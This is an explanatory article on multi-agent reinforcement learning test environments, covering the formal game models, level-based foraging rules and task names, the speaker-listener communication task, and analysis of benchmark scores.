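# Level-based foraging and speaker-listener as test environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning

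## Games with several learning agents, and the words used to classify them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds of play, or episodes, it adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to raise its return, the total reward it collects in one episode. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same world, and each agent's reward can depend on what the others do.

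Researchers usually try out new methods on small games. Two of these are level-based foraging, in which agents on a grid collect food that may be too heavy for one agent alone, and speaker-listener, in which one agent knows the goal and only the other can move. Some researchers test a method on both games and argue from the results that it works across different kinds of problem. The strength of this argument depends on what "kind of problem" and "works" mean, and researchers use both terms loosely.

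A research group at the University of Edinburgh, which maintains a widely available version of foraging, distinguishes tasks from environments in its overview, *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*. A task is one specific configuration of an environment, with the size of the world, the number of agents and other settings fixed. An environment is then a game with adjustable settings, and its tasks can differ greatly.

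### The formal model

The standard model for such games is the partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by these ingredients:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, and a probability distribution over starting states;
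- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ;
- the probabilities that a given state and a given combination of actions lead to a particular next state and particular observations;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, the world moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward and observation. The observation may leave out much of the state, so each agent's policy has to rely on the history of that agent's observations. Each agent tries to maximise its own return. Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

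Several simpler models are special cases of this one. If every agent sees the whole state, the model is a stochastic game. If there is only one agent, it is the problem of acting on incomplete information. The most important special case here is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which all agents have the same reward function.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that a Dec-POMDP and a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff are "the same tuple" under two names. Sharing the reward takes one line of code, but it changes what it means to solve the game. A team with one shared reward can look for a best joint policy. When rewards are separate, a change that helps one agent may hurt another, so theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by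 changing only its own policy.

Every best joint policy in a shared-reward game is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium can be worse than the best joint policy by any amount. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn K if both choose 1, earn nothing if both choose 0, and lose P if their choices differ. Once both have settled on 0, neither can switch to 1 alone without losing P, however large K is. Agents with no conflict of interest can therefore still get stuck with a poor joint policy.

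### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive

A task's reward functions determine its kind. A two-by-two table is enough to show each kind. Agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and each cell lists agent 1's reward first.

A task is cooperative when all agents receive the same reward at every step. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, illustrate this with a coordination game, in which the agents only have to make the same choice:

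| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

A task is competitive when one side's gain is the other side's loss, so that the rewards always add up to the same constant. In matching pennies agent 1 wants the coins to match and agent 2 wants them to differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A task is mixed-motive when the agents gain by working together but also have partly conflicting interests. The classic case is the prisoner's dilemma, here with Garrido-Merchán's numbers:

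| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each, while they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Papers do not apply these labels uniformly, and "mixed" causes the most confusion. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses it for anything that is neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive. This class is wider than mixed-motive, as the stag hunt shows. In the textbook's version, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. The rewards are not identical, so the task is not cooperative by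 the definition above, but both hunters prefer the same outcome and there is little conflict between them.

The Edinburgh group also uses "collaborative" for a similar kind of task, in which the agents' ultimate goals are aligned but their rewards differ. Its example is PressurePlate, a game where agents hold doors open for one another and each earns reward for being near its own plate. The same overview uses "mixed" in another sense, for an environment that supports more than one type of task, and lists foraging as mixed for that reason. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) describes its three test games as one cooperative, one mixed and one competitive. Foraging is again the mixed game, but here the word describes a single configuration of it. Readers who see "foraging (mixed)" in a table therefore can't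 tell from the word alone whether the agents' interests conflict.

A game's label also depends on which agents are learning. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) includes two competitive games, one of them a predator-prey chase, as cooperative tasks. In these versions, a pretrained policy controls the opposing side, and the remaining agents share one reward.

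### Why learning alongside other learners is hard

From one learner's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán proves that if the game is fully observed and the other agents keep their policies fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is a best response to those particular partners. When all the agents learn at once, the same action in the same state starts to produce different results as the others change. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it means the usual guarantee that single-agent learning will converge no longer applies.

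In the stag hunt, both agents act more or less at random early in training. Against a partner who picks each option half the time, going for the stag earns 2 on average and going for the hare earns 2.5. Each agent therefore shifts toward the hare, which lowers the average reward the other gets from going for the stag. Albrecht and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a reason why independent learners can end up with the safe outcome, in which both hunt hares, even though both would prefer to hunt the stag together.

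Credit assignment is another problem. Suppose three foraging agents try to pick up the same item, two of them are strong enough to lift it together, and all three receive a reward of 1. The third contributed nothing, but its learning rule still reinforces the action it took. Maisonhaute and colleagues give a worse case, in which an agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects one, and the shared reward reinforces walking away. Shared rewards make the problem worse, but even if only the two successful lifters were rewarded, each would still have to work out which of the others had helped.

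A single agent that sees only part of the world's state can keep a running estimate of that state and act on it. With several agents, such an estimate is not enough, because what happens next depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen.

Garrido-Merchán calculates the loss in a small example. A victim is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and each must enter a door. They score 10 if both choose correctly, −10 if both choose wrongly, and a penalty if they choose different doors. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. If the penalty is −2, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, and they average 5.36. If it is −20, following the signals averages −0.4, so they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0. Agents that ignore their observations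 in a test game have therefore not necessarily failed to learn, because doing so can be the best available policy when the penalty for miscoordination is large enough.

### The main families of method

Treating the whole team as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions would avoid some of these problems. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size (two agents with six actions each have 36 combinations), and in many applications no central controller can communicate with all the agents. Most methods therefore let each agent choose its own actions. The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues covers nine of them, in three families.

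Independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent estimates the return that will follow each of its possible actions, called the Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In IA2C and IPPO, each agent trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the expected return. IPPO differs from IA2C mainly in that it limits how much each update can change the policy, so it can safely make several updates from the same batch of experience.

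The other two families rely on centralised training with decentralised execution. Agents may use one another's information while they learn, but each acts on its own observations afterwards.

Methods with a centralised critic give the critic information that the actor doesn't have, which is possible because only the actor is needed after training. In MADDPG, the critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. MAA2C and MAPPO are versions of IA2C and IPPO whose critic estimates the value of the overall state. COMA addresses the credit assignment problem directly by comparing the expected return of the action an agent took with the average expected return under that agent's policy, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

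Value decomposition splits the team's return into one Q-value per agent. VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of the individual values. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network, constrained so that the agents' individually best actions together form the team's best joint action.

Four of the nine algorithms (IQL, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX) keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. The other five learn only from fresh experience and need more of it. The benchmark's foraging and speaker-listener experiments used 20 million training steps for these five and two million for the four with a buffer.

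Reusing experience reduces the amount of new data an agent needs, but it can mislead the agent when the environment is non-stationary. Albrecht and colleagues give an example from chess. An opening that worked against a beginner stays in the buffer as a success after the opponent has learned the reply, so the agent keeps learning from it.

### Three things "general" can mean

Claims that a method is general run together three different achievements, which the sections that follow keep apart.

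The weakest kind of generality is an algorithm that researchers can retrain on many tasks. The benchmark measures this by training each algorithm from scratch on each of 25 tasks, with settings such as the learning rate tuned separately for every environment. A good result means that the same algorithm can learn many tasks. It doesn't show whether an agent trained on one task could do anything useful in another, or with another team.

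A second achievement is a single policy that copes with a known set of partners. The agent-modelling paper by Papoudakis and colleagues has this form. Only one agent, the controlled agent, learns. Its partners follow policies from a fixed set of K, each equally likely at the start of an episode, and nobody tells the controlled agent which one it has met. Its aim is to maximise its average return over that set:

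(1/K) Σₖ E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | partner k ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the controlled agent's own rewards at successive steps. Each game has ten prepared partner policies. The agent has to recognise what sort of partner it has within one episode, which is harder than playing with one familiar teammate. But a high average over the ten partners seen in training does not show how well the agent would play with a new one.

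The third achievement is coping with partners never met in training, and success on the training task may be no evidence of it. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols agree. One training run settles on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1". Both runs achieve a perfect return, but a pair made up of one agent from each run scores 0, even though both agents act correctly by the standards of their own training. Pairing agents from separate runs is called cross-play, and it reveals a failure that averaging the scores of the original teams would hide.

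## The rules of level-based foraging

Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy of the University of Edinburgh introduced level-based foraging in 2013 to test an agent that has to work with teammates it knows nothing about, without agreeing beforehand on who does what. The full version of their paper, *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), contains the original rules.

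### The original game

The game takes place on a rectangular grid. Each cell is empty or holds one player or one food. Every player and every food has a level, a positive whole number that works like strength for a player and like weight for a food.

A player has five actions: move north, east, south or west, or load. A move succeeds only if the target cell is empty and inside the grid. To collect a food, one or more players must stand in cells next to it and load, and their levels must add up to at least the food's level. A player of level 2 can collect a food of level 2 alone but needs help with a food of level 3.

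No food lies on the border of the grid, and no two foods are directly side by side. Every food therefore has four cells from which players can load it, and no food's level is too high for four players to load it together. A player who helps to load a food receives a reward equal to the food's level. On every other step, the player loses 0.01.

These rules suit a test with unknown teammates because the value of walking to a heavy food depends on whether anyone else will come. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy programmed some teammates to always go to the closest food they could see, and others to go to the closest food they could lift alone. A player who needed help with a heavy food could wait a long time for a teammate of the second kind. The agent under test saw the whole grid and everyone's levels, but it had to predict what its teammates would do next from their moves. The researchers measured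 how often it finished the game and its payoff per step when it did.

### The open-source version

Most current work uses an open-source implementation from the same university. Its first package dates from April 2019, according to piwheels' release list, *lbforaging*. The Edinburgh group published its first paper using the implementation in 2020.

This version adds a sixth action, doing nothing, and removes the penalty for each step, so by default agents receive a reward only when they collect food. If an agent tries an impossible action, such as walking into a wall, the program treats it as doing nothing. Positions and levels are random and change between episodes, as *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. An agent may be the strongest in one episode and the weakest in the next, so it can't settle into a fixed role.

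An agent's observation is a list of triplets (x, y, level), first for the foods and then for the agents. With three foods and two agents, it contains 15 numbers. According to Papoudakis and colleagues, the coordinates start from the bottom-left square of the area the agent can see. The triplet (−1, −1, 0) stands for anything the agent can't see and for food that is already gone.

The observation format section of the project's documentation is empty, and Ecosyste.ms' *semitable/lb-foraging issues and pull requests* lists several questions from users about the format. POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, which documents an adaptation of the same code, specifies that the observing agent's triplet comes first among the agents and that the other agents follow in a consistent order. In this adaptation, the foods have no fixed order, so the first food triplet may describe a different food a few steps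 later.

An episode ends when the agents have collected all the food or run out of steps. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, two agents on a 9×9 grid have 50 steps to collect five foods.

### Reading a task name

Researchers identify a foraging task by a name such as Foraging-2s-10x10-3p-3f-coop:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Foraging | The environment |
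| 2s | A sight radius of two cells, so each agent sees a 5×5 square centred on itself; without this part, agents see the whole grid |
| 10x10 | The size of the grid |
| 3p | Three agents ("players") |
| 3f | Three foods |
| coop | Forced cooperation; without this part, agents may be able to lift some foods alone |

In code, the name also ends in a version number, such as v3. The ready-made tasks that Papoudakis and colleagues describe have grids from 5×5 to 20×20, two to five agents and one to ten foods. The notation varies between papers. The benchmark shortens "coop" to "c" and moves the sight radius towards the end, as in 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes "s1" for a radius of one cell.

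The environment's name leaves out three important settings: the step limit, the highest level an agent can have, and whether the agents share their rewards. For an 8×8 grid with two agents and three foods, one set of instructions on GitHub uses a limit of 25 steps, while *EPyMARL 2.0*, the Edinburgh group's post about its training software, uses 50.

Some researchers also change the game's rules. In *NestRL* (2026), a study of how agents adapt to human partners, there are three foods, each with a visible type, and the episode ends as soon as two agents collect one of them together. The challenge is to guess from the partner's movements which food the partner is heading for.

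### What makes a task harder

On a larger grid, agents come across food less often and use more of their steps walking. Extra foods make the first one easier to find, but agents have more to collect before time runs out. On the benchmark's 15×15 grid with four agents, eight of the nine algorithms collected a smaller share of the possible reward with five foods than with three.

Adding agents can make a task harder or easier. Papoudakis and colleagues expect it to make a task harder because more agents have to coordinate, but a larger team also comes across food more often. In their results for the 15×15 grid with five foods, seven of the nine algorithms scored higher with four agents than with three.

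Limited sight adds a search problem. With a radius of 2 on a 10×10 grid, an agent sees at most 25 of the 100 cells, and it often can't tell whether a partner is on its way.

Forced cooperation usually makes the biggest difference, because it removes the easy rewards that agents could collect alone. Papoudakis and colleagues describe it as a setting in which all agents have to load each food at the same time. *LLM-Guided Communication* gives a more exact rule, in which each food's level equals the sum of the three lowest agent levels. With two or three agents, this is the sum of everyone's levels, so everyone has to take part. With four or more agents, the rule doesn't guarantee cooperation. For example, if four agents have levels 1, 1, 1 and 3, every food has level 3, and the strongest agent can load it alone. The paper nevertheless describes its six-agent task as one in which no agent can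 collect food alone.

The setting's name in the code, "force_coop", is also confusing. In POSGGym, the setting makes the agents share all rewards, but an agent can still lift a light food alone.

### A short episode

Suppose two agents play on a 5×5 grid without forced cooperation and can see the whole grid. Coordinates run from (0, 0) in the bottom-left corner to (4, 4) in the top-right. Agent A (level 1) starts at (0, 0), and agent B (level 2) starts at (1, 1). A light food (level 2) is at (1, 3), and a heavy food (level 3) is at (3, 1).

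A's first observation contains the triplets (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 3) for the foods, (0, 0, 1) for itself and (1, 1, 2) for B. With a sight radius of 1, A would still see B, but both food triplets would be (−1, −1, 0).

| Step | Agent A (level 1) | Agent B (level 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves east to (1, 0) | Moves north to (1, 2) | B is next to the light food |
| 2 | Moves east to (2, 0) | Loads | B collects the light food alone, since 2 ≥ 2 |
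| 3 | Moves north to (2, 1) | Moves east to (2, 2) | A is next to the heavy food |
| 4 | Loads | Moves east to (3, 2) | A's attempt fails, since 1 < 3 |
| 5 | Loads | Loads | They collect the heavy food together, since 1 + 2 ≥ 3, and the episode ends |

At step 4, A is in the right place and takes the right action but gets nothing because B is still walking. If A had then given up and B had loaded at step 5, B would have failed too, because the game doesn't combine attempts from different steps.

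### Why random exploration rarely finds the joint load

Early in training, agents act more or less at random and can learn only from rewards they happen to come across. Suppose A and B are both standing next to the heavy food, and each chooses randomly among its six actions. The probability that both load in the next step is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. Each agent also has about a 50% chance of walking away in that step, since three of its six actions take it to a cell that doesn't touch the food. They have only about a 4% chance of loading the food before one of them leaves. An agent beside a food it can lift alone has a 25% chance of loading it before walking away.

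The agents must also arrive at the same food at the same time. In a forced-cooperation task with two agents and two foods on an 8×8 grid, random play would produce a joint load about once every 5,700 steps. This is a rough estimate that assumes each agent is equally likely to be in any free cell. Joint loads would be rare, but about 350 would still occur in the two million training steps that the benchmark gave to algorithms with a replay buffer.

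With three agents and three foods on a 10×10 grid, the same calculation gives one joint load about every 2.7 million steps. An algorithm trained for two million steps would have almost a 50% chance of never receiving a reward, and one trained for 20 million would receive only seven or eight on average. If each agent could lift every food alone, random play would produce a successful load about every 16 steps.

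The benchmark results fit these estimates. Most of the algorithms learned forced cooperation with two agents, but Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any of them to learn it with three or more. They suggested this version as a challenge for research on exploration.

The problem can also arise without the "coop" flag, when a food happens to need a particular combination of agents. For this reason, *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports that it is practically impossible to reach a rewarded state by random play in its hardest foraging tasks, which have three agents and two foods on an 11×11 grid. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes harder foraging tasks, some with more agents, to put more weight on exploration.

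Another approach is to reward partial progress. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses a task in which three agents must load a single food together. The team earns 0.33 the first time each agent reaches the food and a further 1 when the agents load it. This makes the task easier to learn, but a good score no longer shows that an algorithm can learn to load the food jointly without the intermediate rewards.

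Once agents have found the joint load, repeating it is much easier because they don't need to agree on when to act. An agent that walks to a food and keeps loading, as A does in the example, will succeed as soon as enough partners do the same. Papoudakis and colleagues note that simply going to food and trying to pick it up, especially when others are close, can be a reasonable policy that is hard to improve on.

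### Versions and speed

Task names run from v0 to v3, while the software package has its own version numbers, from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0. The documented example settings have stayed the same from the early v0 instructions on GitHub to the v3 instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *Level-based Foraging (LBF)*, a copy of the project's page after its September 2024 update. In these settings, the highest agent level is 3, agents see the whole grid, and they have 50 steps.

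Most changes before v3 were small. Contributors added an alternative observation format that gives the agent a map of its surroundings instead of a list of triplets. According to Safety CLI, package 1.1.1, from April 2022, corrected the stated limits on observation values. The project's change list also includes a fix for a bug in the maximum agent level, which could affect results because agent levels help determine food levels.

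The largest change came with v3 and package 2.0.0 in July 2024, when the Edinburgh group moved the environment from Gym to Gymnasium. Both are standard interfaces between a learning program and a game. OpenAI staff stopped maintaining Gym in 2021, and by 2024 the group was finding the old version increasingly difficult to install. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents Gym's maintained successor.

The move did not change the rules of foraging, but it broke older code. Starting an episode now returns extra information along with the observations, and users can set a random seed to reproduce a starting position. The program also distinguishes episodes that end because the food is gone from those that run out of time. This can matter for learning because no reward remains once the food is gone, whereas a time limit may interrupt agents that were about to collect some. Researchers can install version 1.1.1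 of the package to rerun older experiments.

Foraging is fast to simulate. Papoudakis and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps of each benchmark task on one thread of a personal computer. A foraging step took between 0.12 and 0.26 milliseconds, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 steps per second. A speaker-listener step took 0.085 milliseconds, and a StarCraft step took between 0.78 and 2.5 milliseconds. The time per foraging step depends mostly on the number of agents, and a larger grid adds little. At the slowest foraging speed, 20 million steps take about 85 minutes, not counting the time the algorithm spends learning. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* reports that the easiest foraging tasks take only a few minutes to solve.

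The AI company InstaDeep rewrote the game to run faster for its collection of environments, which it introduced in *Jumanji* (2023). The new version uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code and can run many copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor. In the source code of InstaDeep's *Level-Based Foraging*, the program first moves the agents and resolves collisions in each step, then checks every food for agents loading next to it, and then assigns the rewards.

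The default task in InstaDeep's version has two agents and two foods on an 8×8 grid, with full sight and forced cooperation. It is much like a common task in the original, but the highest agent level is 2 instead of 3 and the time limit is longer. InstaDeep's documentation gives the limit as 200 steps, while the code sets it to 100. A second page, InstaDeep's *Level-Based Foraging Environment*, lists invalid actions and collisions as reasons for an episode to end, but in the code an episode ends only when the agents have collected all the food or reached the time limit. Researchers who compare scores from the two versions therefore need to set the levels and the step limit themselves.

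## The rules of speaker-listener and the code it requires

In speaker-listener, the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, but only the listener can move. The two agents so have to agree on what each message means, whereas foraging agents mainly have to get to the same place at the same time.

### From a particle world to a standard task

The task grew out of a simulated world for studying how language might arise. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) describes this world, in which agents are particles that move on a plane among coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark. At every step it can broadcast one symbol from a vocabulary of up to 20, and the symbols have no meaning at first. All agents follow the same policy. There are no fixed speakers or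 listeners, and any agent may need to tell another what to do.

The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and one another. On new test episodes, their average reward for reaching their goals was −0.392 with messages and −0.920 without. Without messages, all the agents went to the average of the landmarks' positions. When the researchers switched off the symbols but let agents see one another, the agents instead looked at the right landmark, led the other agent towards it or pushed the other agent there.

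*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) adapted this world to compare learning algorithms. It gave the agents different roles and introduced six tasks, including "cooperative communication" between a speaker and a listener. In OpenAI's released code, this task is named simple_speaker_listener, the source of its usual name.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, later included the task in PettingZoo, its library of multi-agent games. It then moved the task to a separate package, MPE2. According to Farama's *Multi Particle Environments 2*, the maintainers made several small fixes to OpenAI's code, such as making the rewards consistent and cleaning up some observations. Scores from the original code and from Farama's versions may therefore not match exactly.

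### The rules in the code

At the start of each episode, Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener* places both agents and three landmarks (one red, one green and one blue) at random in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. It then picks one landmark at random as the goal. By default, an episode lasts 25 steps, even if the listener reaches the goal sooner.

| | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
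| Observes | 3 numbers: the goal's colour, as red, green and blue values | 11 numbers: its own velocity (2), the position of each landmark relative to itself (6) and the speaker's latest message (3) |
| Chooses from | 3 messages | 5 moves: left, right, down, up or no action |

Each move is a push, so the listener needs a few steps to pick up speed and keeps drifting for a while after it stops pushing.

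The speaker sees only the goal's colour. It can't see where the landmarks or the listener are, so it can't give directions or correct a listener that is going the wrong way. It can only indicate which landmark is the goal. The listener hasn't received a message when the episode starts, so it makes its first move without any information about the goal.

Lowe and colleagues say the listener sees the landmarks' colours, but in Farama's code it sees only their positions. This makes no practical difference because the positions always come in the order red, green, blue.

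The substitutes for language in Mordatch and Abbeel's world don't work in speaker-listener, because the speaker can't move, the agents pass through each other, and the listener can't see the speaker. A modified copy of OpenAI's *multiagent particle envs* code makes the task harder by hiding landmarks that are more than a fixed distance from the listener.

The task is cooperative, and both agents' reward at each step is minus the squared distance from the listener to the goal:

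r = −[(x_listener − x_goal)² + (y_listener − y_goal)²]

Papers often leave out the square when describing the reward. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020), for example, describes the reward as proportional to the negative distance. With the square, a listener that halves its distance to the goal cuts its penalty to a quarter, so the first few steps, when the goal is still far away, account for much of the total. A listener that has no information about which landmark is the goal also does best to wait at the centre of the landmarks. With plain distance, it would do best to wait at the point with the smallest total distance to the three landmarks, which is usually somewhere else.

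The number of messages is also confusing. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists ten, from say_0 to say_9, but the same page gives the size of the speaker's action as three, as does the code. The foundation's newer page for MPE2 repeats the list of ten.

### Six perfect codes

To solve the task, the speaker has to send a different message for each goal, and the listener has to go to the right landmark for each message. The mapping from goals to messages is the pair's code. With messages A, B and C, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes:

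| Goal | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Code 5 | Code 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Green | B | C | A | C | A | B |
| Blue | C | B | C | A | B | A |

These codes are all equally good, because sending a message carries no penalty and the reward depends only on where the listener is. If both agents swapped the meanings of A and B, every episode would go as before. Chance events early in training determine which code a pair ends up with, so two pairs that both play perfectly may be unable to understand each other's messages.

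A speaker can also settle on a poor code. If it always sends the same message for the same colour, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible policies. Six are perfect codes. In another 18, two colours share a message, and in the remaining three, the speaker sends the same message for every colour.

If the speaker really had ten messages, as the documentation suggests, 720 of its 1,000 possible policies would be perfect codes, so a policy picked at random would have a 72% chance of being perfect, compared with 22% for three messages. Mordatch and Abbeel saw a similar effect when they tried a smaller vocabulary. Learning got stuck with different concepts sharing a symbol. They kept the limit at 20 symbols and added a small penalty to discourage agents from using more than they needed.

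### What it costs to ignore the speaker

If the messages carry no information, the listener's best policy is to go to the centre of the three landmarks and stay there. The average penalty for doing this can be calculated from the rules.

Each coordinate of a landmark is uniform between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3. The centre is the average of three landmarks, one of which is the goal. The variance of the difference between the goal and the centre is therefore (1/3) × (1 − 1/3) = 2/9 in each coordinate. Adding the variances for the two coordinates gives an average squared distance of 4/9. A listener that stays at the centre for 25 steps therefore gets an average total penalty of 25 × 4/9, or about 11.1.

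The same reasoning works when the messages carry some information. If a message leaves the listener with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three landmarks, its best waiting place is their average position weighted by those probabilities, and its average penalty there is

(2/3) × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²) per step.

This gives the cost of each type of code, not counting the cost of getting to the waiting place:

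| Speaker's code | Number of codes | Where the listener should wait | Average cost per step | Cost over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different message for each goal | 6 | At the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Two goals share a message | 18 | At the goal, or halfway between the two that share a message | 2/9 | 5.6 |
| The same message for every goal | 3 | At the centre of all three | 4/9 | 11.1 |

Travel adds a lot to these figures, because even with a perfect code the listener is penalized during the steps it takes to reach the goal. The average squared distance between the listener's starting point and the goal is 4/3, so a listener that never moved would accumulate a penalty of about 33.3 over the episode.

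The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues can be used to estimate the penalty from the listener's travel to the goal. The two best algorithms, MAPPO and MAA2C, reached average returns of −10.68 and −10.71. Because the algorithms are different, their nearly equal scores suggest that both are close to the best possible. A team with a perfect code receives no penalty once the listener is on the goal, so most of the 10.7 must come from travel. This is equivalent to the listener staying at the starting point for eight steps and then jumping to the goal.

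The benchmark also describes a local optimum, a poor solution in which learning can get stuck, with returns of around −17. A listener that ignores the speaker and goes to the centre should get about this much. Its trip is shorter than a trip to the goal, with an average squared starting distance of 8/9 instead of 4/3. If the travel penalty shrinks in proportion, it falls from 10.7 to about 7.1, and adding the 11.1 penalty for waiting gives a total of 18.2. The true penalty should be a little smaller, because a shorter trip also takes fewer steps.

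A return of −10.7 is therefore a very good score, and the gap between ignoring the speaker and understanding it perfectly is only about six points. An average of −12 may include a run that failed completely, since four training runs at −10.7 and one at −17 would give that average.

Scores from different papers may also be on different scales. EPyMARL, the Edinburgh group's training software, adds up the agents' rewards in cooperative tasks, and *EPyMARL 2.0* confirms that this was the original behaviour and is still the default. The speaker and the listener receive the same penalty, so the total should be double. But the benchmark's scores fit a single count better. If the penalty counted twice, the penalty for waiting at the centre would be 22.2 before any travel, so a listener that ignored the speaker couldn't score −17.

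Doubling may also explain the scores in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022), which compared five ways of training agents to send discrete messages. Average returns on speaker-listener ranged from −21.5 for the best method to −32.2 for the worst. Halved, these are −10.8 and −16.1, close to the benchmark's scores for a nearly perfect team and for a team stuck at the local optimum. If the scores were doubled, the agents trained with the worst method learned to communicate very little.

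### Why learning can stall

Early in training, the speaker chooses its messages more or less at random, so they carry no information and the listener does best to ignore them. The speaker's choice then has no effect on the reward, and the speaker has nothing to learn from. Game theorists call this kind of Nash equilibrium a babbling equilibrium.

Trying to leave this equilibrium carries no penalty. If the speaker sends A slightly more often when the goal is red, the listener gains by favouring red slightly when it receives A. This rewards the speaker for sending A when the goal is red, and a code can develop.

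The code is hard to learn because the gain is tiny at first. Suppose each message raises the probability of one goal from 1/3 to 1/3 + e and lowers the other two equally. By the formula above, a listener that uses this information optimally reduces its penalty by e² per step. If e is 0.1, the listener can guess the goal correctly 43% of the time instead of 33%, but its penalty at the waiting place falls only from 0.444 to 0.434. The penalty varies much more than this between episodes because the landmarks are closer together in some than in others. A learning algorithm has to detect the small improvement despite this noise, while the other agent is also changing.

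A code in which two goals share a message can also be hard to leave. Suppose the speaker sends A for both red and green and C for blue, so B is unused. To improve the code, the speaker has to start sending B for either red or green. But the listener has little experience with B and may go to the wrong place. If it does, the reward falls and the speaker learns to stop using B.

### The 2017 experiment

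Lowe and colleagues used the task to show that MADDPG, which they introduced in the same paper, could do something older methods could not. They trained six algorithms for 25,000 episodes, with ten runs each, and counted an episode as a success if the listener got within a short distance of the goal.

DDPG is the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. In DDPG, each agent's critic receives only that agent's own observations and actions. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. REINFORCE, actor-critic and TRPO adjust the policy directly. REINFORCE, the simplest, makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. Actor-critic adds a critic, and TRPO limits the size of each change to the policy.

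| Algorithm | Average distance from the goal | Episodes in which the listener reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.33 | 13.6% |

The percentages are shares of episodes, not of training runs that found a perfect code. Lowe and colleagues note that a listener that understands the speaker sometimes hovers just outside the target area, and that one that always goes to the middle sometimes ends up at the right landmark by luck. The 16% of episodes in which MADDPG failed therefore include some in which the listener understood the speaker, and some of the older methods' successes were luck.

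According to Lowe and colleagues, the listener under the older methods learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. With DDPG, the speaker repeated the same message whatever the goal was. The distances for DDPG and DQN roughly fit this description, but those for TRPO, actor-critic and REINFORCE are too large. If the starting positions matched those in Farama's code, a listener that never moved would be about 1.04 away from the goal on average, or 1.33 if the column contains squared distances. The listeners trained with those three methods ended up further away than that, so at least some of them must have been moving away from the landmarks.

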